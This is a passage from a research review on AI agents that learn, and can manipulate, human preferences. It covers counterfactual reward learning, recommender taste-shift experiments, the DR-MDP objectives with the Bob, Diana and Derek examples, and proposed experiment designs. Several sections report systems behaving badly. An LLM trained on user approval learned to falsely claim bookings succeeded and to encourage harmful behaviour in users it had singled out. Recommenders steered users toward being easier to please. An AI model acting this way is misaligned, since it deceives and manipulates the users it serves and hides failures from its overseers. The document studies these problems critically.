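The assistant expects to do better by asking during the call, because it will then conclude that she has the goal it can always satisfy. But her tap during the call gives no information about her goal, and the fast train suits her only half the time. An assistant that allowed for distraction would expect 0.50 from asking during the call, and would wait. A better human model therefore protects the woman, because the assistant reads her taps correctly and has no reason to seek out careless ones.

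If a company trains the assistant to maximise the share of suggestions that users confirm, training could favour asking when users would confirm anything, even if the assistant never reasons about any of this.

A designer could remove the opportunity by fixing in advance when the questions are asked, or by letting the woman choose. Either choice would lose some of the benefit of well-timed questions, such as the attention saved by the robot that called its teacher only when it knew of no approved action. The designer would also have to control the wording and the display, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed people's answers by altering those alone.

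Modelling distraction doesn't help if both answers are sincere. The woman may really care more about comfort when she is tired. Then the two "parents" disagree, and somebody has to decide which one counts. And if she had no preference until the assistant asked, any process that relies on her answer is influenceable.

The influence doesn't have to last, either. If an assistant asks for her priorities right after praising the fast train, it can keep her answer on file long after the effect of the praise has faded.

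### What she would have said without the agent

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain the general method behind the counterfactual agent in the grid. An agent told to maximise "the reward that was written in this envelope an hour ago" can't affect its instructions. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it refers to what somebody would have written had they never turned the agent on, the agent again can't affect it. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own note about what that person would have written.

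To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the right reward function as the one the process would have reached under that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent can act in any way, but the definition of the goal it should pursue no longer includes its actual behaviour. For the travel assistant, the default might be to ask one neutrally worded question when the woman opens the app herself.

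The designer now has to choose the default, and that choice can determine the answer. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so her opinion became the correct one. "What she would have said without the agent" is also not fully defined for a woman who would never have considered the question without it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes further difficulties. The agent has to predict events that never happened, which it can learn to do only if the causes of the person's answers are stable and work the same way in the actual world as they would have under the default. The calculation can also take a lot of computing power.

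The agent may also ignore a real change of mind. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that the cheap coach arrives at 3 a.m., and she switches to the fast train. Under the default, she would not have learned the arrival time and would have chosen the coach, so a strictly counterfactual assistant would still book it.

An uninfluenceable learning process also doesn't limit how the agent gathers information. The agent can still gain by reaching its conclusion sooner, even though it can't gain by pushing that conclusion in one direction. The 2019 paper gives the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user about her preferences.

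An agent that treats answers as evidence about a fixed preference, as in CIRL, is another attempt at an uninfluenceable design. Its weakness is that the designer has to supply the human model. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the Boltzmann model does not describe answers that the agent has tampered with, such as approval of a house with hidden flaws. The counterfactual design avoids having to specify a human model but has to predict the alternative world.

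Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must get a great deal right in advance. The 2019 paper suggests a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though the learning process will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the learning starts to cause problems, the user can freeze the reward function as it stands.

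### Recommenders that make users easier to please

Optimisation can lead an agent to follow these incentives without anybody programming it to. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted in response to what they saw. Each taste was an angle on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step, and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximise it over the whole interaction.

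The next table gives three scores for the recommended items, based on the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
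| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to a part of the circle where they were easier to please. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when measured by the users' original tastes. The step-by-step recommender also moved users, though less, so an agent can shift preferences without planning to.

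The penalised recommender was also trained for the long term, but its objective gave equal weight to all three scores. It lost about 30 per cent of the engagement and did far better on the other two scores. The method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of the users learned from their past clicks. The learned model was less reliable as a warning system, giving the unpenalised recommender trained on it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

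The default policy here is random recommendations, which raise the same objection as the walk to the mother. They stand in for "no recommender", but a random feed also influences people, and the penalty also discourages changes that users would welcome. Carroll and colleagues state that they chose the set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Their results show that ordinary training can produce a recommender that acts on this incentive where it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms. The problem extends beyond recommenders. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing alignment techniques can reward questionable influence whenever preferences can change.

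### Language models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the closest experiment to the travel assistant in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down. Another language model played the users and gave the ratings.

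In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second tactic works by changing the user's preference, which can earn the agent approval even when it can't deliver what the user originally wanted.

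In a personal-advice simulation that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made those who tried it enjoy it and then rate the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful action far more often.

The researchers expected more resistance in real therapy-like conversations, where many people would value an honest reply over encouragement. So they varied the share of users who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent did, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this model from the original.

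Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- Mixing in safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests.
- Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

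The experiment tests what happens when approval is the target and the system can affect approval by means other than doing a good job. It does not directly test a goal-inference agent, because these models do not track hypotheses about a person's goal. It also provides little evidence about slow influence over months, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and in runs with up to ten, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm.

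### Would real users reward it?

All these users were simulated, and real people might behave differently. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a later study of models optimised for simulated audiences, notes that real users can use outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem. Williams and colleagues cite one study with real people, by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

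In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence. They searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her own value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three effects received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

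A system trained directly on these ratings would therefore have some incentive to produce such conversations. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from other users.

Companies that use RLHF usually optimise against a reward model, also called a preference model, instead of the raw ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias towards agreement in the preference data can carry over into a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested whether something similar happened with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distorting replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely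 changed the share of distorting ones, so this preference model neither passed on the incentive in the raw ratings nor corrected the behaviour. However, the program that classified the replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

Asking for feedback later might help in some cases. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were well below average where users had already acted on the AI's words and often regretted it. But ratings stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, and most of those users still held it. Waiting to ask for a rating protects a person only if she finds out in the meantime that something went wrong.

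## Which preferences should the agent serve once they have changed?

An agent can know exactly how a person's preferences have changed and still not know which ones to serve. Suppose the woman tells the travel assistant in January to refuse any request for an expensive ticket, because she is saving for a house. In June she asks for the fast train and tells the assistant to ignore what she said in January. She is sincere both times. The assistant knows all there is to know about what she wants, but it still has to decide whether to book the train.

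*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count. It finds that each rule either rewards the agent for influencing people in ways they would probably object to or prevents it from doing much good. The analysis assumes that the agent already knows every reward function the person could have and how she moves from one to another. A real agent would have to learn this, but the assumption strengthens the conclusion, because the problem remains even when the agent has this knowledge.

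### A reward function that the agent can change

The standard model of step-by-step decisions, a Markov decision process, has a single fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP):

⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. Each θ in Θ is a "cognitive state" of the person, which includes anything that affects how she judges the agent's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so one action can change both.

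Each reward function can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. In the evening, for example, the woman may have a firm view about what the assistant should do the next morning, when she will be tired and in a hurry.

A designer could treat θ as one more fact about the world and keep a single reward function that depends on it. But that designer has either chosen to score each step by the person's feelings at the time, which is one of the eight contested rules, or has not yet chosen a rule. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that once somebody has decided how to score a whole sequence of events, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward, so the mathematics is not the obstacle.

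Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt a different objection, that people have one true set of preferences and apparent changes are only errors. They add that even if such preferences exist, nobody has a reliable way to recover them, partly because of the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show a conspiracy video to a man called Bob. The video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing.

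| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows a video |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system's score at each step is whatever Bob feels at that step. The first video scores −100 because Bob is still in his natural state when the system shows it, and every later video scores 100.

| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for showing a video at every step |
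|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system therefore gains by influencing Bob whenever its horizon, the number of steps it plans for, exceeds two. Natural Bob would object, giving three videos a total of −300, because he doesn't want to see them even at times when he is a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist would give the same three videos a total of 300.

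Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing a video is best under one of his reward functions, while always showing one is best under the other.

One definition of influence compares a policy with inaction, where the system always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it makes her reward functions develop differently than they would under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences her. Side effects count as influence, so an agent can have an influence incentive without planning to change anyone. Some earlier definitions counted only changes that the agent could exploit directly in training.

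### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's case fits a more general pattern. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two possible reward functions, in a finite world without chance events. She starts with one reward function, a particular action moves her to the other, and she can't go back. The theorem compares the average reward per step with and without the change, judging each step by the reward function she has at the time. If some policy does better after the change than any policy could without it, then every best policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. This is because any loss from making the change happens once, while the gain continues at every later step. (Bob falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the reasoning is similar.) The condition only requires her to be easier to please after the change, whether or not she wanted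 to change.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon can prevent some manipulation, but it can also hide the harm that influence does later. A system that plans two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and it can't carry out a manipulation that takes three steps. In another example from the paper, a recommender can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the user more at first, but it makes him disillusioned with the recommendations, so he gets less out of them later. A recommender that considers only the next step shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly shows news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, although a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted.

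Influence can be worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

A designer may also misjudge how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video for its predicted effect on the total time a user spends watching in that session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose, even though it seems to make one choice at a time.

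### Relying on the person's view at a particular time

Four of the eight objectives use the reward function that the person actually has at some point during the interaction.

*Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's feelings at that step, because she is the one living through it. Reinforcement learning recommenders that maximise engagement do something similar. Bob is the main counterexample, because this objective favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The result can be defended as making his life better if the numbers are right, but that defence assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. If the numbers came from asking Bob, each version could also exaggerate. Natural Bob could overstate his objection until influencing him no longer increased the total reward,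 the conspiracy theorist could raise his score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Real-time reward can also favour influence that every version of the person opposes. Suppose she initially gives the agent 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her, but once influenced she gives it 25 and 20. Both versions prefer that the agent do nothing, but the influenced version scores both actions higher, and she changes back if the agent stops influencing her. Over ten steps, the agent gets 185 if it influences her at every step but the last, and only 50 if it leaves her alone.

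*Myopic reward* also uses her current feelings but considers only the next step, so the agent has no reason to change her for later gains. This rule fails with clickbait, and if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a myopic system would also keep showing him videos.

*Final reward* scores everything by the reward function the person has at the end, because people often judge more wisely in hindsight. It gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. A single video is enough to make Bob value that video at 100, so the agent gains by influencing him even with a horizon of one step. In the paper's version of the travel assistant's dilemma, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up truly satisfied with eating badly. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward because people compare a model's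 replies after reading them, so the model can gain by winning them over.

*Initial reward* uses the reward function the person had at the start. This seems to give the agent no reason to change her preferences, but it may give the agent a reason to prevent changes, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to change him back if he recovers. Retraining the system on his latest preferences would not necessarily help, because he would ask for more videos. In an example based on the cooking game Overcooked, a player starts out caring only about delivering plates, but would come to enjoy handling onions if he tried it. A robot that serves his initial preferences would block his way to the onions.

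An agent that maximizes initial reward can even change the person into someone who hates the result. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If it does, he becomes a poet and dislikes the life, with a reward of −10 at every step. An assistant that serves his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway. The example also works with a more negative reward, so there is no limit to how unhappy this objective could make him.

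A CIRL agent is somewhat like this fourth rule, since it assumes that one θ, fixed at the start, is correct throughout. It might treat the woman's June request as weak evidence against her January instruction, even though she has changed her mind.

### Relying on what would have happened without the agent

Two other objectives use the inaction policy as a baseline, much as the counterfactual agent described earlier uses a default policy to define its goal.

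*Natural-shift reward* scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had at that time if the agent had done nothing. This allows the person's preferences to grow in ordinary ways instead of holding them to their first opinion. The recommender study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues included a similar score. But without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so an agent with this objective also pushes him into a life he dislikes. Similarly, a user who never saw clickbait would still be attracted to it, so the recommender keeps serving it to the actual user, who is tired of it.

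*Constrained real-time reward* considers only policies under which the person's reward functions develop exactly as they would without the agent. Among these, it picks the policy that best satisfies her at each step. This protects Bob, Derek and the clickbait reader, but it also rules out help that works by changing people, such as education or therapy. It might also prevent the travel assistant from telling the woman when the cheap coach arrives, because θ can include beliefs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but acknowledge that beliefs are hard to separate from preferences.

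Both objectives, like the counterfactual agent, also depend on the choice of baseline. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing news as doing nothing. A designer who chose clickbait as the baseline would protect a different course of development.

### Choosing one version of the person, or satisfying them all

Under *privileged reward*, the designer chooses one reward function as the right one, perhaps what the person would want if she were better informed and free of biases. If the designer chooses well, the agent may behave well. But somebody has to make that choice, and serving the chosen version of the person does not guarantee that she will remain that version. For example, if the designer privileges Derek's ambition, the assistant turns him into the unhappy poet.

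The last objective requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have:

Expected value of the policy under R_θ ≥ expected value of inaction under R_θ, for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the agent must choose one it can't make better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. Unlike real-time reward, ParetoUD doesn't compare how strongly different versions of the person feel.

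The test works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors think either career is better than staying stuck. The agent may therefore encourage either one. For Bob, however, only inaction passes. If that is the case in some application, Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that its designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

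The rule also gives a veto to every version of a person that the agent could bring about, including versions that only manipulation could produce. If conspiracy-theorist Bob dislikes a reliable news service, his veto can keep it from natural Bob, even if nobody ever shows Bob a conspiracy video.

### Two stories with the same numbers

Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or leave her alone, in which case she would stay tired. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and 100 for each later one.

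The next table shows which policy each objective favours if Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired, with a horizon of at least three steps. Where several policies tie under an objective, it shows the one that Carroll, Foote and colleagues considered least desirable.

| Objective | Shows Bob conspiracy videos | Nudges Diana to exercise | Pushes Derek into poetry | Shows clickbait |
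|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Myopic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural-shift | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained | No | No | No | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |
| Privileged | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen | Depends on the version chosen |

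Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. No general rule in the table does both, and no other rule that considers only states, actions, probabilities and scores could, because these are identical in the two cases. A designer could favor natural Bob and energetic Diana, but would have to make a separate choice for each, which would be impractical for an assistant that handles thousands of different situations.

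One objection is that the description is incomplete, because if conspiracy videos are worse than exercise, the scores should reflect that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but think it quite plausible that an agent would learn similar scores for both cases in practice, since it learns them by asking people who feel strongly either way. Their argument shows that these ingredients are not enough, but it doesn't rule out a richer model that also records whether the agent lied or whether the person could easily have refused. They suggest one such extension themselves, letting people score the change from one reward function to another as well as the events that follow.

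### What makes a change legitimate?

Societies change people's preferences on purpose and often approve of it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give as examples moral education, public health campaigns against smoking and the treatment of addiction. They also cite their earlier research, in which students changed their educational preferences after learning that some of their beliefs about education were false. So an agent that never influenced anyone's preferences could not do some of the things we praise teachers and doctors for.

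The earlier tests for telling a new preference from a changed report do not settle which influences are acceptable, because manipulation can also produce a real and lasting preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why the preference changed. If people are forming a moral view as they answer questions about it, their later answers reflect a better-formed preference and should ideally count. If their answers merely fluctuate, the developer should use a training method that tolerates noise. But to choose between these responses, the developer must know why the answers changed, and the answers alone may not show this.

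A popular test is whether the person approves afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Energetic Diana passes this test, but so does conspiracy-theorist Bob, because the influence that changed him also changed how he judges it.

Pettigrew (2022) therefore proposed that a nudge should have the person's approval both before and after it happens. This test protects Bob, but it seems to forbid nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. Pettigrew avoids this problem in some cases by asking for the person's overall judgement, which also gives weight to what she values at other times. Diana might then approve of a nudge even while she is tired and finds it annoying. But the agent would have to find out how much weight she gives to her values at other times, and she may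 change those weights too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe their ParetoUD rule as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test to longer series of actions.

The woman's instruction in January raises a different issue, because she was trying to limit what her later self could do. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people make rules for themselves and ask outsiders to enforce them. The assistant could enforce her plan more reliably than she would. But economists mostly studied cases such as smoking, where it is fairly clear which course is better. The woman's case is less clear, because by June she may have saved enough for the house.

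### Acceptable trade-offs instead of an optimum

Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without such an answer, and also live with results showing that no voting system can satisfy every reasonable requirement. They propose that designers look for acceptable trade-offs between two risks. Designers who allow only unambiguously good help may end up with an agent that does too little, while those who decide which influence is acceptable may decide wrongly.

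This seems sensible, but it leaves much of the original question open. What counts as acceptable also depends on who is asked and when. Bob accepts the videos once he has watched them, so a company that measured acceptability by surveying its current users could approve the policy that changed them. A friend usually advises one person they know and sees some of the consequences, whereas a company can apply one policy to millions of users. That we can help friends acceptably is therefore limited evidence that a designer could write down a policy that does the same.

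Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their examples have limits. They chose scores they thought people might report, but the cases are simple and invented. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The framework also gives each person a small set of known reward functions, while a real person's preferences may change in ways that nobody listed.

### Limits on how an agent may change someone

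Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They overstate this by saying that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction always meets the requirement of being no worse than inaction, but in Taylor's case it is not Pareto-efficient, because either career is better for every possible version of Taylor. Their objection still holds wherever possible versions of the person disagree strongly.

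They propose that an agent should pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

- Her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values should not come into too much conflict with one another.
- At the end, she should not strongly regret the course that events took.
- The agent should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- The agent should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
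- The less certain the agent is about what she wants, the more it should keep her future options open.

Unlike the basic DR-MDP, this model treats beliefs separately from preferences, which could help it distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy videos would probably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the fourth limit forbids them, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. The second limit would protect Derek if he came to regret becoming a poet, but it would not protect Bob, because he has no regrets once he is a conspiracy theorist, which is also why final reward fails.

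The third limit compares the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

distance(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π₀) ≤ δ

This has to hold at every step t, and the distances must total no more than a fixed budget. But comparing averages can miss large changes. If an agent had an even chance of making the woman care far more about speed or far less, the two possibilities could cancel out, leaving a measured distance of zero. The DR-MDP definition of influence compares the full range of possible outcomes, which would detect such a change.

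Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure regret or conflict, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor instead of no tutor. They acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, because leaving those preferences alone could do more harm than changing them. In their view, the requirements should become stricter as a system gains influence, so an assistant that remembers a user and advises her for years would need stronger safeguards than one she consults once.

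## What experiments would test whether the agent is robust?

Researchers need to know a person's actual goal to check whether an agent has inferred it correctly. If they ask her, they rely on the kind of answer that the agent may have misread, and asking may change her preference.

Researchers can test the effects of distraction by giving people a goal and paying them for reaching it, because the goal is then known and stays fixed. To test whether the agent changes people's preferences, they can let people follow their own preferences, randomly assign them to groups, some of which the agent never questions, and compare the groups.

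### Paying people to want something

Economists call paying people to pursue an assigned goal "induced value". Vernon Smith developed the idea in the 1960s and published it in *Experimental economics* (1976). In a typical laboratory market, a buyer gets a private list of what the experimenter will pay for each unit the buyer acquires. The units have no other value, so if the buyer prefers more money to less, the experimenter knows how the buyer ranks every outcome.

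In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), Smith warns that besides money, people care about effort, what others earn, and winning for its own sake. He recommends keeping payments private and making them large compared with the difficulty of the task. Effort is the main problem in a test of distraction. The experimenter knows what each outcome pays but can't observe how much effort the participant spends thinking, so the net value to the participant remains uncertain. A participant who answers carelessly to get back to other work may be making a sensible decision.

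Induced value, in which experimenters pay participants to pursue a given goal, is less useful for testing whether the agent changes people's preferences. A participant who wants speed only because experimenters pay her for it will want it as long as they keep paying, however persuasive the agent is.

### Groups that nobody questions

The Solomon four-group design separates the effect of a treatment from the effect of measuring people beforehand. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups: measured first and then treated, treated only, measured first only, and neither. They measure everyone afterwards.

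McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed ten studies with this design. In one, Norwegian students trained to teach their peers about sex, and some first filled in an 80-item questionnaire. The table shows how many of the sexually experienced students, six months later, had used a condom the last time they had sex.

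| | Questionnaire first | No questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% | 43% |
| No training | 51% | 52% |
| Apparent effect of training | +19 points | −9 points |

In an ordinary trial, researchers would have given everyone the questionnaire and concluded that the training worked. But the group with training and no questionnaire had only 49 students, and the difference was no longer significant after 12 months. The other nine studies contained little evidence that measurement changes the effect of a treatment. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to settle the question.

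### Design A (proposal): distraction

Design A uses induced value to test whether an agent that allows for lapses performs better with a busy person. Each participant plays a traveller and privately receives one of two cards. One card pays 20p for every hour a trip saves and 10p for every £10 it saves, and the other reverses these rates. The travel assistant isn't told which card the participant has. It asks her to choose one ticket from each of several pairs, then books either a trip that saves eight hours or one that saves £80. She earns £1.60 if the booking suits her card and 80p if it doesn't.

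Half the participants only answer the assistant, while the other half also copy words against the clock for 2p a word, much as people did while teaching the robot in the Active AMPS study. Within each half, participants are randomly assigned one of two agents. The standard agent uses the Boltzmann formula and assigns a probability of 0.88 to an answer that suits the person's goal. The lapse agent also assumes that 30 per cent of answers are guesses. Both agents start from even odds, list the tickets in random order, and book once they are 95 per cent sure.

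The researchers would record three outcomes:

- lost reward, which is the best trip's payment minus the booked trip's
- the probability that the agent gives to the wrong goal
- interruptions, counted both as questions and as words left uncopied

When the questions are equally hard, the standard agent books once one goal leads the other by two answers, while the lapse agent needs a lead of three. The predictions for people with two tasks then depend on how the copying affects their answers.

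| Effect of the second task | Wrong bookings, standard agent | Wrong bookings, lapse agent | Questions, standard agent | Questions, lapse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 30% of answers are guesses, scattered at random | 8.5% | 2.7% | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 30% of people guess throughout | 16.3% | 15.2% | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The standard agent is 98 per cent sure whenever it books, so scattered guesses would make it overconfident. The lapse agent would make about a third as many mistakes as the standard agent. But if some people are distracted throughout, the lapse agent asks many more questions and gains almost nothing, because it treats each guess as independent.

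Even with scattered guesses, fewer mistakes may not leave people better off. If a participant copies ten words a minute and each question interrupts her for six seconds, each question costs her 2p. On average, the lapse agent would save her 4.6p in wrong bookings but cost her 4.4p in lost copying.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human model from the effect of asking more questions. A standard agent that had to be 99 per cent sure before booking would also wait for a margin of three, and would behave exactly like the lapse agent. Each participant should therefore also answer a fixed set of four hard questions and two easy ones, where the gap in value is four times as large in the easy questions, so that both agents can interpret the same answers.

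If 30 per cent of those answers are scattered guesses, the agents would favour the wrong goal about equally often (5.8 and 5.2 per cent of cases). But the standard agent would be more than 99 per cent sure of the wrong goal in 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent for the lapse agent. Chan and colleagues measured this kind of error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the true goal. An agent that stayed at even odds would score 1 bit, while the standard agent would average 0.50 bits and the lapse agent 0.18.

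### Design B (proposal): influence

Design B uses a real trade-off between time and money to test whether an agent's questions change what people want. All participants read the same short fact sheet and then talk to an assistant for ten minutes.

| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| No questions | Talks about an unrelated subject |
| Neutral questions | Asks people to trade minutes against money, with the wording and order chosen at random |
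| Leading questions | Asks about the same trade-offs but always mentions the time saved first and calls the faster option the usual choice |
| Open persuasion | Announces that it will argue for saving time, then does so using only the fact sheet |

Afterwards, participants make a series of choices in private, such as whether to leave ten minutes early or stay to earn another 50p. Some choices concern subjects that the assistant never raised, such as whether to pay for faster delivery. The researchers pick one choice at random and carry it out, so every answer could have consequences. Participants make similar choices three months later. The researchers then tell each person what the assistant was trying to do and let them revise their answers before carrying one out.

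A random half of each group also makes such choices two weeks before the conversation. The no-questions and persuasion groups then form a Solomon four-group design, which can show whether making the earlier choices changed the effect of persuasion.

| Hypothesis | Private choices straight after | Three months later | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only told the assistant what it seemed to want | No shift | No shift | No shift |
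| The influence is temporary | Shift towards time | No shift | No shift |
| People form a preference when asked | Follow the wording each person saw first | Still follow it | No firm prediction |
| People's preferences change and they accept the change | Shift towards time | Shift remains, including on new subjects | Most keep their choices |
| People's preferences change and they reject the change | Shift towards time | Shift remains, including on new subjects | Many change back |

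"Shift" here means a difference from the no-questions group, which serves as the inaction baseline. That group makes its first choices straight after the conversation, and making them could affect what it chooses at three months. An extra group that makes its first choices at three months would show whether it does.

Design B can also test the agent when no individual's true preference is known. Random assignment makes the groups' average preferences about the same before the conversation. Suppose half the no-questions group prefers to save time. If the agent concludes that 50 per cent of the neutral group and 65 per cent of the leading group prefer this, its choice of questions has changed its conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues would call its learning process riggable. If 65 per cent of the leading group also choose to save time in private, the agent has described the group's present choices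 correctly but helped to produce them. If only 50 per cent do, it has misread the group. These averages don't identify the people it got wrong, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

The disclosure may also influence people, since someone who resents being steered might overcorrect. The no-questions group should therefore get a similar explanation and the same chance to revise, which would show how often people change their choices simply because they can. Even if people keep their new preference after the disclosure, that doesn't make the influence acceptable, since Bob also approved of the videos that had changed him.

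### How many people the experiments need

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 393 people per group.

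| Difference (standard deviations) | People per group | Where a difference of this size appears |
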